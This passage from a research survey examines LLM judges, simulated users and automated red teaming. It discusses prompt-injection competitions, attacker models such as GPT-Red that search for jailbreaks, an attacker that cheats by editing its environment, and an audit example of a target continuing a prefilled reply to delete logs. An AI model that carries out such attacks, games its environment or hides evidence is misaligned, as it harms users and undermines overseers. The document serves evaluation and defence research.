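Errors in the answer key may account for some of this correlation. If a reference label is wrong, every judge that gets the case right is counted as making the same error. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reduced this problem by using questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each answered by 100 people. Nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9 percent of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would almost always have matched it.

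Ahlqvist and colleagues averaged the scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their audits. If those two models' errors on audit transcripts also have a correlation of 0.60, the pair is equivalent to 1.25 independent judges.

### SimulatorArena

So far, the judges and the people have read the same text. Evaluators often want to replace the user too, and still learn how real users would rate the target. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested this substitution by collecting 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine AI assistants on either a mathematics problem or a document such as an email. Each person then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. In the simulated version, GPT-4o played the user and, in a separate step, rated the finished conversation.

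The researchers gave the simulated user a profile of the person it stood for, covering habits such as message length. The table shows the rank correlation between human and simulated ratings for the profiles the researchers judged best. A group is one assistant at one level of difficulty or with one type of document.

| Ratings compared across | Tutoring | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Individual conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 |
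| 27 groups | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The main result is the correlation of about 0.7 across groups. The figures for individual conversations are low partly because people disagreed with each other. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point 42 percent of the time, and no simulator could match both ratings in those cases.

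The 0.37 for documents is low partly because people gave seven of the nine assistants almost the same average rating, between 8.45 and 8.82, so the order of those seven was largely arbitrary. The simulation could still pick out the two clearly worse assistants, but it would be a poor way to choose among the other seven.

Dou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the original human conversations. Across the 27 groups, its ratings had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. Simulating the user as well lowered the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70, so for documents, replacing the user reduced the correlation more than replacing the rater did.

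These results are probably somewhat inflated. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the same conversation whose rating the simulation was meant to reproduce, and nobody has such a profile for a future user. Without profiles, the correlations across groups were 0.61 and 0.55. Simulated users also tend to give overly positive feedback, and correlation doesn't detect this because it would be just as high if the judge added a point to every score.

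### One model as both user and judge

GPT-4o played both roles in that experiment, which is a common arrangement. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) states that the simulator, judge and target should come from different families, but uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as both simulator and main judge. It argues that this is acceptable because the simulator never sees the scoring rubric, and it also reports results with a DeepSeek judge. Changing the judge shows whether the scores depend on which model grades the transcripts, but not what a different simulator would have said.

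The danger is that the simulated user and the judge miss the same problems. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe advice in 100 conversations. The simulated user recognises the problem and objects in 70 of them, and the judge, scoring independently, also recognises it in 70.

| Who recognises the unsafe advice | Unrelated blind spots | Same blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49 | 70 |
| Only one | 42 | 0 |
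| Neither | 9 | 30 |

The user and judge disagree in 42 conversations when their blind spots are unrelated, which gives evaluators a reason to check those conversations. If they share the same blind spot, they always agree, and more than three times as many failures go unnoticed.

Missing information seems especially likely to cause this. Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed that Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge, was better at recognising appropriate content than at spotting omissions, such as a missing warning about a predicted credit score. A simulated customer with the same weakness wouldn't ask for the warning.

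Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six models from four families answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, then compared their answers with real surveys to measure how much error the models shared. All six models shared 58 percent of the error variance. Zerhoudi then estimated the shared error from real answers in seven countries and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. This reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, but the models disagreed with each other exactly as much as before, so their disagreement had not revealed the shared error.

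This experiment compared models that were all playing the same role. A user and a judge do different jobs, so their errors may overlap less. Using different model families for the two is still sensible, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. On general comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. *HACHIMI-II* (2026), which simulates students, used a judge from a different family than the simulator, and the researchers also checked candidate judges against three people's labels on 200 turns for each dimension before choosing one.

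### When people disagree about harm

All these comparisons treat the human majority or consensus as correct. For questions about harm, that can be a mistake.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked 637 people to rate the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. The raters came from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24. The researchers then repeatedly drew one panel of five raters from a single group and another five from everyone else. Among 450 images chosen for possible bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each tended to flag 24 to 28 images that the other panel passed.

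A judge that always matched the overall majority would pass those images every time. It would look reliable because it was consistent, and the score would not show that anyone had objected.

Group membership explains only part of such disagreement. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 written prompts. Their demographic and psychological traits explained about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, or 7 percent with interactions between traits included. Features of the prompts explained 27 percent. Both studies deliberately used material that people were likely to disagree about, so ordinary chatbot replies would probably divide people less.

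Some disagreement is also error. *DICES Dataset* (2023), an earlier collection of over 2.5 million safety ratings, calls for better ways to separate sincere differences from careless rating and badly designed tasks. One way is to ask the same raters again a week later and to ask new raters from the same group. If a rater reverses her answer, the first one was probably noise, but a group's objection probably isn't noise if the new raters repeat it.

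Models are not yet a good source of this variety. In *StereoTales* (2026), model raters typically agreed with each other more than people did about how harmful 1,580 stereotypes were. Rastogi and colleagues told a small Gemma model to rate as a member of a particular group, and its ratings correlated with that group's at only about 0.23, though a larger model might do better.

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tried to preserve disagreement by showing its judge all five human ratings of similar examples, with the raters' reasons, instead of one agreed label. But it validated the judge against the average of the five ratings, which doesn't test whether the judge preserved the disagreement.

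### Settled rubrics and fresh labels

Defenders of automated judging can reply that a developer often has to adopt one rule anyway. If the rule is that a chatbot must refer suicidal users to a helpline, a calibrated judge or panel can check whether the chatbot did so. In *CAREBench*, weighting three judges instead of counting them equally raised the panel's kappa with human labels from 0.50 to 0.55.

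The results from Vishnubhotla and colleagues support this reply and show its limits. Six judges agreed closely on whether an English reply to a violent or criminal request was a refusal (alpha = 0.90), but their agreement on whether advice on matters such as finance was safe was about what chance would produce (alpha = −0.04). Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of that advice unsafe on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give it at all. That view is defensible, and adding judges won't settle whether it is correct. People first have to decide what the rubric means. A judge can then measure whether the target follows the rubric, but not whether the rubric protects the people it is meant to protect.

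All the checks of a human rater's consistency also work for a model judge, and most are easier to run. Blinding, repeated scoring, reversed order and comparison with a second judge need no new human labels. Checking whether the judge is right does require human labels, and old ones may not be enough when the rubric or the kind of failure changes. For example, critique refinement replaced blunt criminal requests with polite, gradual ones. A judge that people had checked only on blunt requests would be untested on the polite, gradual ones.

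The labelled sample must also include conversations that the judge passed. The 65 transcripts that Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled had all been flagged for signs that the target suspected a test. Such a sample is good for finding false alarms but gives little information about missed cases. Suppose a judge passes 9,800 of 10,000 conversations, and people read a random 300 of the 9,800 without finding a failure. They can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the passed conversations are failures, but that could still be nearly 100 conversations.

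## Models that stand in for human attackers

In automated red teaming, a language model does some or all of an attacker's work, searching for ways to make the target misbehave. Evaluators usually report an attack success rate, which *PersonaTeaming* (2026) defines as the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted.

People use red-team results to claim that a failure exists, that real attackers cause it at a certain rate, or that a search found no serious failure. How closely a simulated attacker must resemble a human one depends on the claim.

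### Showing that a failure exists

To show that a failure exists, evaluators need to establish that the target gave a harmful reply to a message that a real person could send. It doesn't matter who wrote the message. A string of nonsense characters that nobody would think of still counts, because anyone can paste it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism of success rates.

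Evaluators still have to check that a person could send the message. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker model that OpenAI trained. Such a model can cheat by editing parts of the target's environment that no real attacker controls, so the researchers automatically rejected attacks that did this.

Testers also need to check that the requests are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from an earlier study. Only one was a request that would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if answered.

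### Estimating how often attackers succeed

How often real attackers succeed depends on what they want, what they write and how long they keep trying. A simulator therefore needs to match them closely in all three.

Persistence alone can change the result enormously. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds is 98 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one study had given its own method that many attempts per request and a rival method only one, and had reported success rates of 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for the rival.

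Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) show how much real people's persistence varies in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They studied 1,674 users of Crucible, a website with security puzzles in which people try to break protected language models. Only 2 percent of messages succeeded, but users solved 49 percent of the puzzles they attempted. The median user sent 18 messages and the most active sent 37,698, so an attacker model with a fixed budget of messages can't represent both.

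There is less evidence about what attackers write. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compared ordinary conversations with apparent attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chat on measures such as vocabulary and predictability. This suggests that an attacker model that writes elaborate schemes is unlike most human attackers. However, Creo and colleagues identified attempts by how toxic the messages were, so they would have counted a polite, skilful attacker as an ordinary user.

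### Reporting that a search found nothing

A red team's failure to find a serious problem is evidence of safety only if its search would probably have found one that existed. The search therefore has to cover the strategies human attackers would try, though it needn't match how often they would try each one. The red team still has to properly test a strategy that only one attacker in 10,000 would use.

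Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate how much a clean result is worth. Let q₁ be the chance that a red-teaming campaign finds a failure in a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it reports one in an acceptable model. A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, the odds fall to a ninth of what they were. If q₀ is 0.85, they fall only to two-thirds, even though the campaign breaks dangerous models just as often. An attacker that uses only one strategy will have a low q₁, because it will miss any model that is vulnerable only to other strategies.

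In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that the next test session will reveal a new kind of failure. They build on the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If six kinds have each appeared once in 2,000 sessions, the chance is about 0.3 percent. Developers tend to keep testing until the estimate looks low enough, which would invalidate an ordinary margin of error. Li and colleagues' upper bound remains valid however often developers check it.

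The estimate applies only to whatever produced the sessions. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) makes this point about software, where testers have applied the same estimate to automatically generated inputs. The estimate therefore applies to users only if the sessions come from users. An attacker model that keeps repeating itself will soon stop finding new kinds of failure, and the estimate will fall towards zero only because the model is no longer producing new attacks.

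### People and programs on the same targets

For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues held a prompt injection competition with cash prizes and more than 500 participants. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The researchers also ran an automated search on 29 scenarios, using a language model to propose and revise attacks.

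At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, while the search succeeded in 20 (69 percent). Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the search's attacks. But many people worked on each scenario, while the search had one run of up to 800 queries. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the human advantage may have come from having so many different people.

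Newer models do better. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from another prompt-injection competition, held in late 2025, and replaced each human attack with one written by a model. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attackers when it had one attack and no chance to practise on the target. It did better with practice, and GPT-Red succeeded most often. GPT-Red also discovered a type of attack that was new at the time, so models can now do more than recombine known strategies. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. They couldn't test this because their scenarios were fixed in advance.

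On Crucible, people who used automation solved 69.5 percent of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6 percent for people working by hand. Automation includes scripts that people wrote and ran, often after exploring the puzzle themselves. The median time to a solution was 11.6 minutes with automation and 1.5 minutes by hand, but people rarely automate puzzles they can solve in two minutes. People solved two puzzles only with automation and one only by hand. These counts are weak evidence, since only about four people tried one of the automation-only puzzles by hand and about two tried automation on the puzzle solved only by hand.

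*AIRTBench* (2025) gave some of the same puzzles to AI agents. Only 6 percent of people solved one called "turtle", but three models did, each in under 20 minutes. On another, 99 of 444 people succeeded and none of the 11 listed models did. *AIRTBench* says agents solve in minutes what takes people days or weeks. This probably exaggerates the difference in effort, because Mulla and colleagues counted all the time between a person's first message and the solution, including breaks, and *AIRTBench*'s human times are similarly long.

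### Attackers that refuse or hold back

A wizard who dislikes a role may play it half-heartedly, and attacker models can do something similar because developers train most models not to help with harm. In early trials for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85 percent of requests to write attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that a small Llama model refused 25 percent of the time in the attacker's role. The problem persists in newer models, as safeguards also blocked some of GPT-5.6 Sol's audits in the experiment by Slater and colleagues.

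An attacker model's refusals distort its success rate. Suppose it receives 100 assignments, refuses 25 and succeeds in 30 of the other 75. Its success rate is 30 percent if evaluators count refusals as failed attacks and 40 percent if they leave them out. Neither figure measures how the target would have handled the 25 refused attacks, which may well have been the most harmful.

Evaluators can count refusals if they can tell them apart from technical errors. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attacks by four models on one deliberately vulnerable system. The models were told the job was professional security work, and none refused. An early draft of the paper reported refusals that were actually errors from the companies hosting the models.

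Some evaluators avoid refusals by choosing attacker models with little safety training. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), this was typical of earlier studies. This practice limits the choice of attackers and may exclude the most capable ones.

A softened attack is harder to spot than a refusal. In *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), models played 800 fictional characters, and other models scored how well each performance fitted the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral heroes to 2.62 for villains, and most of the drop was between flawed but decent characters and selfish ones. The models often replaced subtle malice with open aggression.

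If attacker models also make threats instead of manipulating patiently, they will make targets look too safe, because a target can refuse a threat more easily than it can detect patient manipulation. The size of this effect in red teaming is unknown, because playing a villain in a novel is different from pursuing a concrete goal against a target.

### Attackers that repeat a few strategies

Developers can overcome an attacker model's reluctance by rewarding successful attacks, but the model may then keep repeating whatever works. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this in three training runs, each of which trained an attacker and a smaller target model against each other. Tava regularly had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests and tested them on the target as it was before training.

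To measure variety, Tava converted each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the average distance d between attacks on the same request. The share of the original variety that remains is

retention = Σ d(after training) / Σ d(before training)

where each sum runs over the requests. By the end, first-attempt success had risen from between 0 and 4 percent to between 58 and 81 percent, while retention had fallen to between 0.60 and 0.64. The attacks had also become longer, which affects the measure. Among attacks of similar length, retention was between 0.67 and 0.72.

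During training, the share of successful attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from zero to 63 percent. The starting figure is rough because the untrained attackers succeeded only 20 times in total. The final share also differed between runs, at 79 percent in one and 32 percent in another.

An invented example shows how a high success rate can hide low diversity. Two attackers each send 1,000 attacks to a target with eight weaknesses:

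| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 900 | 200 |
| Attack success rate | 90% | 20% |
| Weaknesses found | 2 | 8 |
| Successes per weakness | 855 and 45 | 25 each |
| Effective number of weaknesses | 1.1 | 8 |

The last row is 1/Σs², where each s is the share of successes that exploit a given weakness. It equals the number of weaknesses if the attacker exploits them all equally often, and approaches 1 if nearly every success exploits the same one.

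If the developer fixes the two weaknesses that attacker A found, A's success rate will fall from 90 percent to zero, but B will still succeed 150 times in 1,000. A developer who had tested only with A would think the target was now safe.

Real attack methods can score well on success but poorly on diversity, or the reverse. *OpenRT* (2026) reports that one automated method succeeded in 97.5 percent of cases against GPT-5.2 with a diversity score of only 0.174, while the most varied methods scored around 0.8. Another method had varied attacks but succeeded in only 11 percent of cases. Diversity scores can also mislead. The one in *PersonaTeaming* measures how few words the attacks share, so it could rate many rewordings of one trick as diverse. Counting the separate weaknesses that the attacks exploit avoids this problem.

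Training can also encourage variety. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single target, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks, and training against many different targets helped. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a reward for attacks that differ from a reference set. The reward slightly lowered success on familiar goals and raised it on new ones, but with some settings the reward made training collapse.

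### What each side does best

The best argument for automation is that it can search for attacks at a scale people can't match. Tava's three attackers wrote 110,592 attacks during training. One automated session on Crucible succeeded on its 614th message, long after most people would have given up. Evaluators can also repeat the search after every fix.

Automation also spares people distressing work. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares red teaming with content moderation, where repeated exposure to distressing material is known to harm mental health. Red teamers face added strain because they play roles and help create the material.

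The argument for using people instead of models as attackers rests on their motives, local knowledge and ability to invent new attacks over time. A real attacker chooses a goal they value, while an attacker model usually gets its goal from the evaluators. A hospital clerk, for example, may know which request nobody double-checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a red team's membership and instructions can affect which risks it covers.

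People also adapt when a defence changes. After training with GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack in the 2025 competition's collection, except one that the scoring had wrongly counted as a success. But people had written those attacks for older models and couldn't revise them for GPT-5.6.

Hired testers don't fully share a criminal's motive either. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind proposes giving its red team extra advantages, since a real attacker might put in much more effort. It adds that more research is needed to relate red-team results to overall risk.

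When given a scenario, the best attacker models now seem at least as good as most people. None of these comparisons tested whether models or people are better at thinking of the scenario, where motive and local knowledge should matter most.

### Varied searches and fixed comparisons

Wizard-of-Oz researchers try to make every wizard behave alike, but differences between attackers are useful in a search for failures because each attacker may try something the others miss. Evaluators should therefore mix people with several attacker models and give them different briefings.

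The same variety makes comparisons between targets unreliable. If an attacker happens to find its best attack while testing only one of two models, their scores will differ even if both have the same weakness. Evaluators can avoid this by searching for attacks first and then replaying the same ones against every target.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) used this approach to test a defence against prompt injection. Seven experts spent 144 hours looking for attacks, at a cost of about $20,000. The researchers pooled the experts' attacks with those from two automated methods and replayed them all against six models.

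A fixed pool of attacks is fair only if it includes attacks developed against each target model. Wallace and colleagues took attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had found against one of nine models and tried them on the other eight, where they often failed. A model released after the pool was complete would therefore look safer than the older ones because nobody had searched for its weaknesses. Evaluators need to search for attacks on the new model with as much effort as they spent on the older ones, add what they find to the pool, and retest the older models.

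## Scripts, training and reporting rules

Replaying a fixed pool of attacks makes a comparison fair because nobody improvises. A wizard, however, has to respond to whatever the participant does, so researchers can't write the whole session in advance. But they can limit what the wizard says, sees and decides, and they can hold practice sessions first.

### Ways to constrain a wizard

*Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira, 2026) compared three levels of freedom for the wizard. Five wizards spoke through a robotic head with 25 people about ethical dilemmas, such as whether courts should use robot judges. In the two stricter versions, the wizard mostly pressed buttons with prepared replies. Up to four buttons changed with the stage of the conversation, and ten others stayed on screen for moves such as disagreeing or asking someone to repeat a remark.

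Researchers can also restrict what the wizard sees and hears. In the strictest of three versions, the wizard saw video and a speech recogniser's transcript but heard nothing, so had to work with the recogniser's mistakes. The second version added live sound. In the third, the wizard wore a virtual-reality headset and spoke freely, and the robot copied the wizard's facial expressions.

Rules can replace some of the wizard's judgement. Pettersson and Wik describe a 2010 study of a conversational companion. The wizard kept a running score of the user's remarks to classify their mood, then replied according to a strategy chosen for that session.

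Software can add the machine's faults, as John Gould's dictation system did when it replaced unknown words with X's. It can also hold back each reply for a set time, which matters because participants react to delays. In a 2008 experiment, children drummed for a robot that drummed back. They drummed longer when it responded late, although the difference was significant only when the robot also used facial expressions and gestures. A wizard who is sometimes slow would add effects like this at random.

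Practice sessions prepare wizards for situations they are likely to meet, but different wizards can still behave differently. Pettersson and Wik cite a 2010 study in which all the wizards had the same training, and protocols based on pilot studies, yet differed in how they interacted with participants.

Researchers can also restrict the human operator gradually. Manolis Mavrikis and Sergio Gutierrez-Santos used this approach to develop teaching software. A teacher playing the software might at first talk to the student, point at the screen and read the student's face. With each round, the teacher can see less and improvise less, until only prepared messages remain. Starting with the strictest version would have hidden what good teachers do when they are free to help.

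In Miniota and colleagues' experiment, the version that constrained the wizard most produced the longest silences and the least connected conversation. People preferred the robot in the virtual-reality version, but that version also had a natural voice and livelier expressions, so the wizard's freedom to speak may not explain the preference. The two button versions are easier to compare, since they differed only in whether the wizard could hear. Silences aren't necessarily a flaw if the planned robot would be just as slow.

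### What 54 robot studies reported

In *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, Riek (2012) checked how often researchers reported such controls in 54 experiments from the main publications on human-robot interaction between 2001 and 2011.

| What the researchers reported | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Constraining what the wizard could produce | 90.7% |
| Using the method in repeated rounds of design | 24.1% |
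| Constraining what the wizard could recognise | 11% |
| Training the wizard before the experiment | 5.4% |
| Measuring wizard error | 3.7% |

The last figure amounts to two experiments. For the other 52, readers had no measurement of whether the robot behaved with participants as the paper described. Some researchers may have trained their wizards or counted errors without mentioning it, so the figures are a better guide to what papers reported than to what researchers did.

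Convenience probably explains the difference between the first and third rows. A researcher who gives the wizard a panel of buttons constrains the wizard's output just by building it. Constraining recognition takes extra work, because a wizard has to miss words on purpose and a model playing a retired librarian has to pretend not to understand "VPN".

### Riek's questions, applied to simulators

Riek proposed a list of questions that authors should answer in their papers, and Pettersson and Wik reprint the list in full. In an automated test, the questions about the wizard apply to the simulator, and those about the user apply to the target.

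| Riek's question | Counterpart in an automated test | How it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| **Wizard** | | |
| How many wizards? | How many simulators, and which exact versions? | Directly |
| Who were they (the researcher, colleagues, outsiders)? | Who developed the simulator, and is it related to the target or judge? | Changed meaning |
| Did the wizard know the hypothesis? | Do the simulator's instructions or materials name the behaviour under test, or describe the target's record? | Directly |
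| What could the wizard produce, and how was this controlled? | What are the full prompts, settings, tools and turn limits? | Directly |
| What could the wizard recognise, and how was this controlled? | What can the simulator see, and what must it pretend not to know? | Changed meaning |
| How did researchers control for wizard error? | Who checked the simulator's messages, how many were wrong, and what happened to those conversations? | Directly |
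| How much training did wizards get, and what kind? | What pilot runs, prompt revisions or fine-tuning came before the reported runs? | Changed meaning |
| **User** | | |
| How many users, in total and per trial? | How many targets, and how many conversations with each? | Changed meaning |
| What were their demographics, and how were they sampled? | None, since evaluators test the model itself and not a sample from a population | No counterpart |
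| What instructions did they get? | What system prompt and tools did the target get? | Directly |
| What did researchers expect users to do? | Which behaviour did evaluators expect, and did they say so beforehand? | Directly |
| Did the simulation convince the user? | How well could the target tell the test from real use? | Changed meaning |
| What did users expect of the robot before and afterwards? | None, since the target keeps no impression of the session | No counterpart |

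The question about training changes most when a model replaces the human wizard. A wizard improves with practice, but a simulator improves only when someone rewrites its prompt or retrains it. Fang and colleagues ran pilot conversations between two models to improve their simulator. Evaluators should report how many versions of a prompt they tried, because a team that keeps revising until the target misbehaves has selected a simulator that produces that result.

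The number of users also has to be interpreted differently in these tests. A thousand conversations with one target model are more like a thousand sessions with one participant who remembers none of the earlier ones than like single sessions with a thousand people. They give a precise estimate for that model but hardly any information about others.

Riek's list has no items on how closely a simulated user resembles a real one, because Riek's users were real people. Evaluators therefore have to add questions about whom the simulated person represents, where the description of that person came from, and how the results compare with those from real people.

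*Scarecrows in Oz* (Williams, Matuszek and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea behind Riek's list to language models used as temporary parts of a robot. It recommended reporting the model's version, its prompts and any fine-tuning, since results can differ between runs and between versions. *Reporting Guidelines for Large Language Models in Human–Robot Interaction* (Matuszek, Williams and colleagues, 2026) added a sample report for an imaginary experiment. The sample identifies the model as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, prints the whole prompt and lists the five days on which the researchers used the model. Dates are worth reporting because a company can change a model it hosts without changing the model's name.

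Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, drafted a standard form that includes the number of trials excluded under each rule. In a test with simulators, evaluators would use this to report how many conversations they discarded because the simulator made a mistake. Bagchi and colleagues also describe a team that found 121 studies relevant to its meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier results, but could use only 26 because of poor reporting.

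### What Anthropic discloses about its audit

Anthropic's in-house audit shows how the table works in practice. These details come from *Automated Behavioral Audit* and from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Subject | What Anthropic discloses |
|---|---|
| Amount of testing | 2,300 sessions per target, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios |
| What the simulator can produce | The target's system prompt, the user's messages and the results of tools |
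| Other powers | Writing part of the target's own reply, having the target write roles other than the assistant, and rewinding or restarting |
| Scoring | A separate judge, using roughly 30 dimensions |
| Whether the test convinced the target | Measurements of awareness that the target doesn't state, and experiments that suppress its internal signs of awareness |

This is more than most of the robot studies reported about their wizards. The first row shows that each scenario ran about twice, so the audit covers many scenarios but gives little information about how much results vary between runs of the same one.

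The third row has no equivalent in a Wizard-of-Oz study, because a wizard can't write part of a participant's reply. If the simulator starts the target's reply with "Sure, I'll delete the logs" and the target carries on, that shows something different than if the target had made the offer itself. Readers need to know in which failures the simulator wrote the start of the reply.

A count of sessions can't show how often the simulator departed from its scenario. A reader would also need the simulator's exact version, instructions and error rate to compare the audit's score with another laboratory's. A shared list of questions would make such comparisons easier for outside reviewers. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, compares one card's transparency with that of four earlier Anthropic cards and of cards from OpenAI and Google.

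### When instructions produce a caricature

Even when a report includes the full prompt, readers can't tell from it how a model will interpret it. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the instructions about mood and manner that τ-bench gives its simulated customers. When one customer's instructions said "You are extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions in asterisks about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset.

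Zhu and colleagues call this directive amplification. Adding the instructions about manner increased GPT-5-mini's average message from 514 to 1,218 characters and its rate of frustrated words from 2.1 to 16.7 percent. GPT-4o's rate rose only from 0.9 to 1.2 percent. Two laboratories that publish the same script could therefore still test their targets against very different customers if they use different models to play them. In a safety test, a simulated teenager who narrates her own sobs would also be easy to recognise as invented.

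Removing the instructions raised the agent's success rate on retail tasks with all six simulators, from an average of 61.4 to 68.4 percent. The average barely changed on airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the instructions made the retail tasks artificially hard, but exaggerated behaviour doesn't explain the pattern of gains well. The agent gained most, 16.7 points, with GPT-4o, whose manner had hardly changed, and only 1.8 points with GPT-5-mini, whose manner had changed dramatically. Some of the instructions may have told customers to be demanding, as some real customers are. The experiment had no human customers, so it can't show which success rate is closer to the one real customers would produce.

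Leaving out all instructions about manner causes a different problem. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted in each of 600 real WildChat conversations, then play the user with only that summary. A judge decided whether the real and simulated conversations matched on each of five dimensions. On the four that concern style and manner, they matched only 6 to 8 percent of the time, because the simulated user wrote polished, complete prose whatever the real user's habits were.

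### Profiles based on real conversations

Zhu and colleagues based the instructions on real people. GPT-4o read each WildChat user's messages and wrote as many as 15 commands, each with examples of what the person had typed. One command was to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, with the example "hmm i think the older people". This produced 7,275 profiles. To prevent copying, the researchers removed any example that came from the conversation they were trying to reproduce.

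| Dimension | Match without profile | Match with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Language and spelling | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| How the user shares information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pacing | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |

The overall match rate rose from 24.2 to 45.3 percent. Excluding technical knowledge, which was nearly always right to begin with, the average rose from 6.9 to 33.3 percent. This is a large improvement, but two-thirds of these remaining comparisons still failed. GPT-4o wrote the profiles, played the users and judged the results, so it may have missed differences that a person would notice.

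The examples seem to limit exaggeration. Zhu and colleagues report that commands alone can produce a caricature, while examples show how strong a habit should be. The anti-copying step removed all the examples for users with only one conversation. Such users made up 41 percent of users in the travel conversations, where language matched 17 percent of the time, and 24 percent in business and finance, where it matched 30 percent of the time. This comparison is only suggestive because the subjects also differ in other ways.

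Matching someone's style doesn't guarantee a better test. When Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench's customers randomly chosen profiles, the agent's average success rate fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks, which they interpret as realistic difficulty. But the largest fall, 15.5 points on retail tasks, came with gpt-oss-20b, which they say ignores the messages containing the profile. Without that model, the average fall is 5.3 points on airline tasks and 1.1 on retail tasks.

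Some of the new failures were also wizard errors. One simulated customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and never agree to cancel, but its hesitant, agreeable profile made it accept a cancellation at the first attempt. Another was supposed to cancel two particular bookings, but its terse profile led it to write "proceed with cancelling the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four. A real customer might be that vague, but this one had left out a detail from its brief. The prompt had told the simulator to give the person's style the highest priority, and the simulator sometimes neglected its task, much as auditors did when they concentrated on realism.

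*CUEing User Simulators* compared simulated customers given such profiles with people who had played the customer in 483 conversations on the newer version of the benchmark. Each simulated customer repeated one person's task, using a profile based on that person's conversation. The study also tested its own method, CUE, which learns a numerical description of a user's behaviour, turns it into commands and adds examples from other conversations.

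| Simulator and profile | How easily a judge spotted the simulation (lower is better) | Error in agent's success rate | Error in share of failures caused by customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no profile | 0.44 | 9 points | 8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, RealUserSim | 0.24 | 11 points | 44 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, CUE | 0.18 | 9 points | 10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, no profile | 0.38 | 21 points | 12 points |
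| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, RealUserSim | 0.32 | 32 points | 62 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, CUE | 0.14 | 12 points | 6 points |

RealUserSim's profiles made the customer seem more human with both models, but they also made the test less accurate. In Gemini's conversations, the share of failures caused by the customer was off by 62 points, so a developer who relied on those conversations would badly misjudge why the agent fails.

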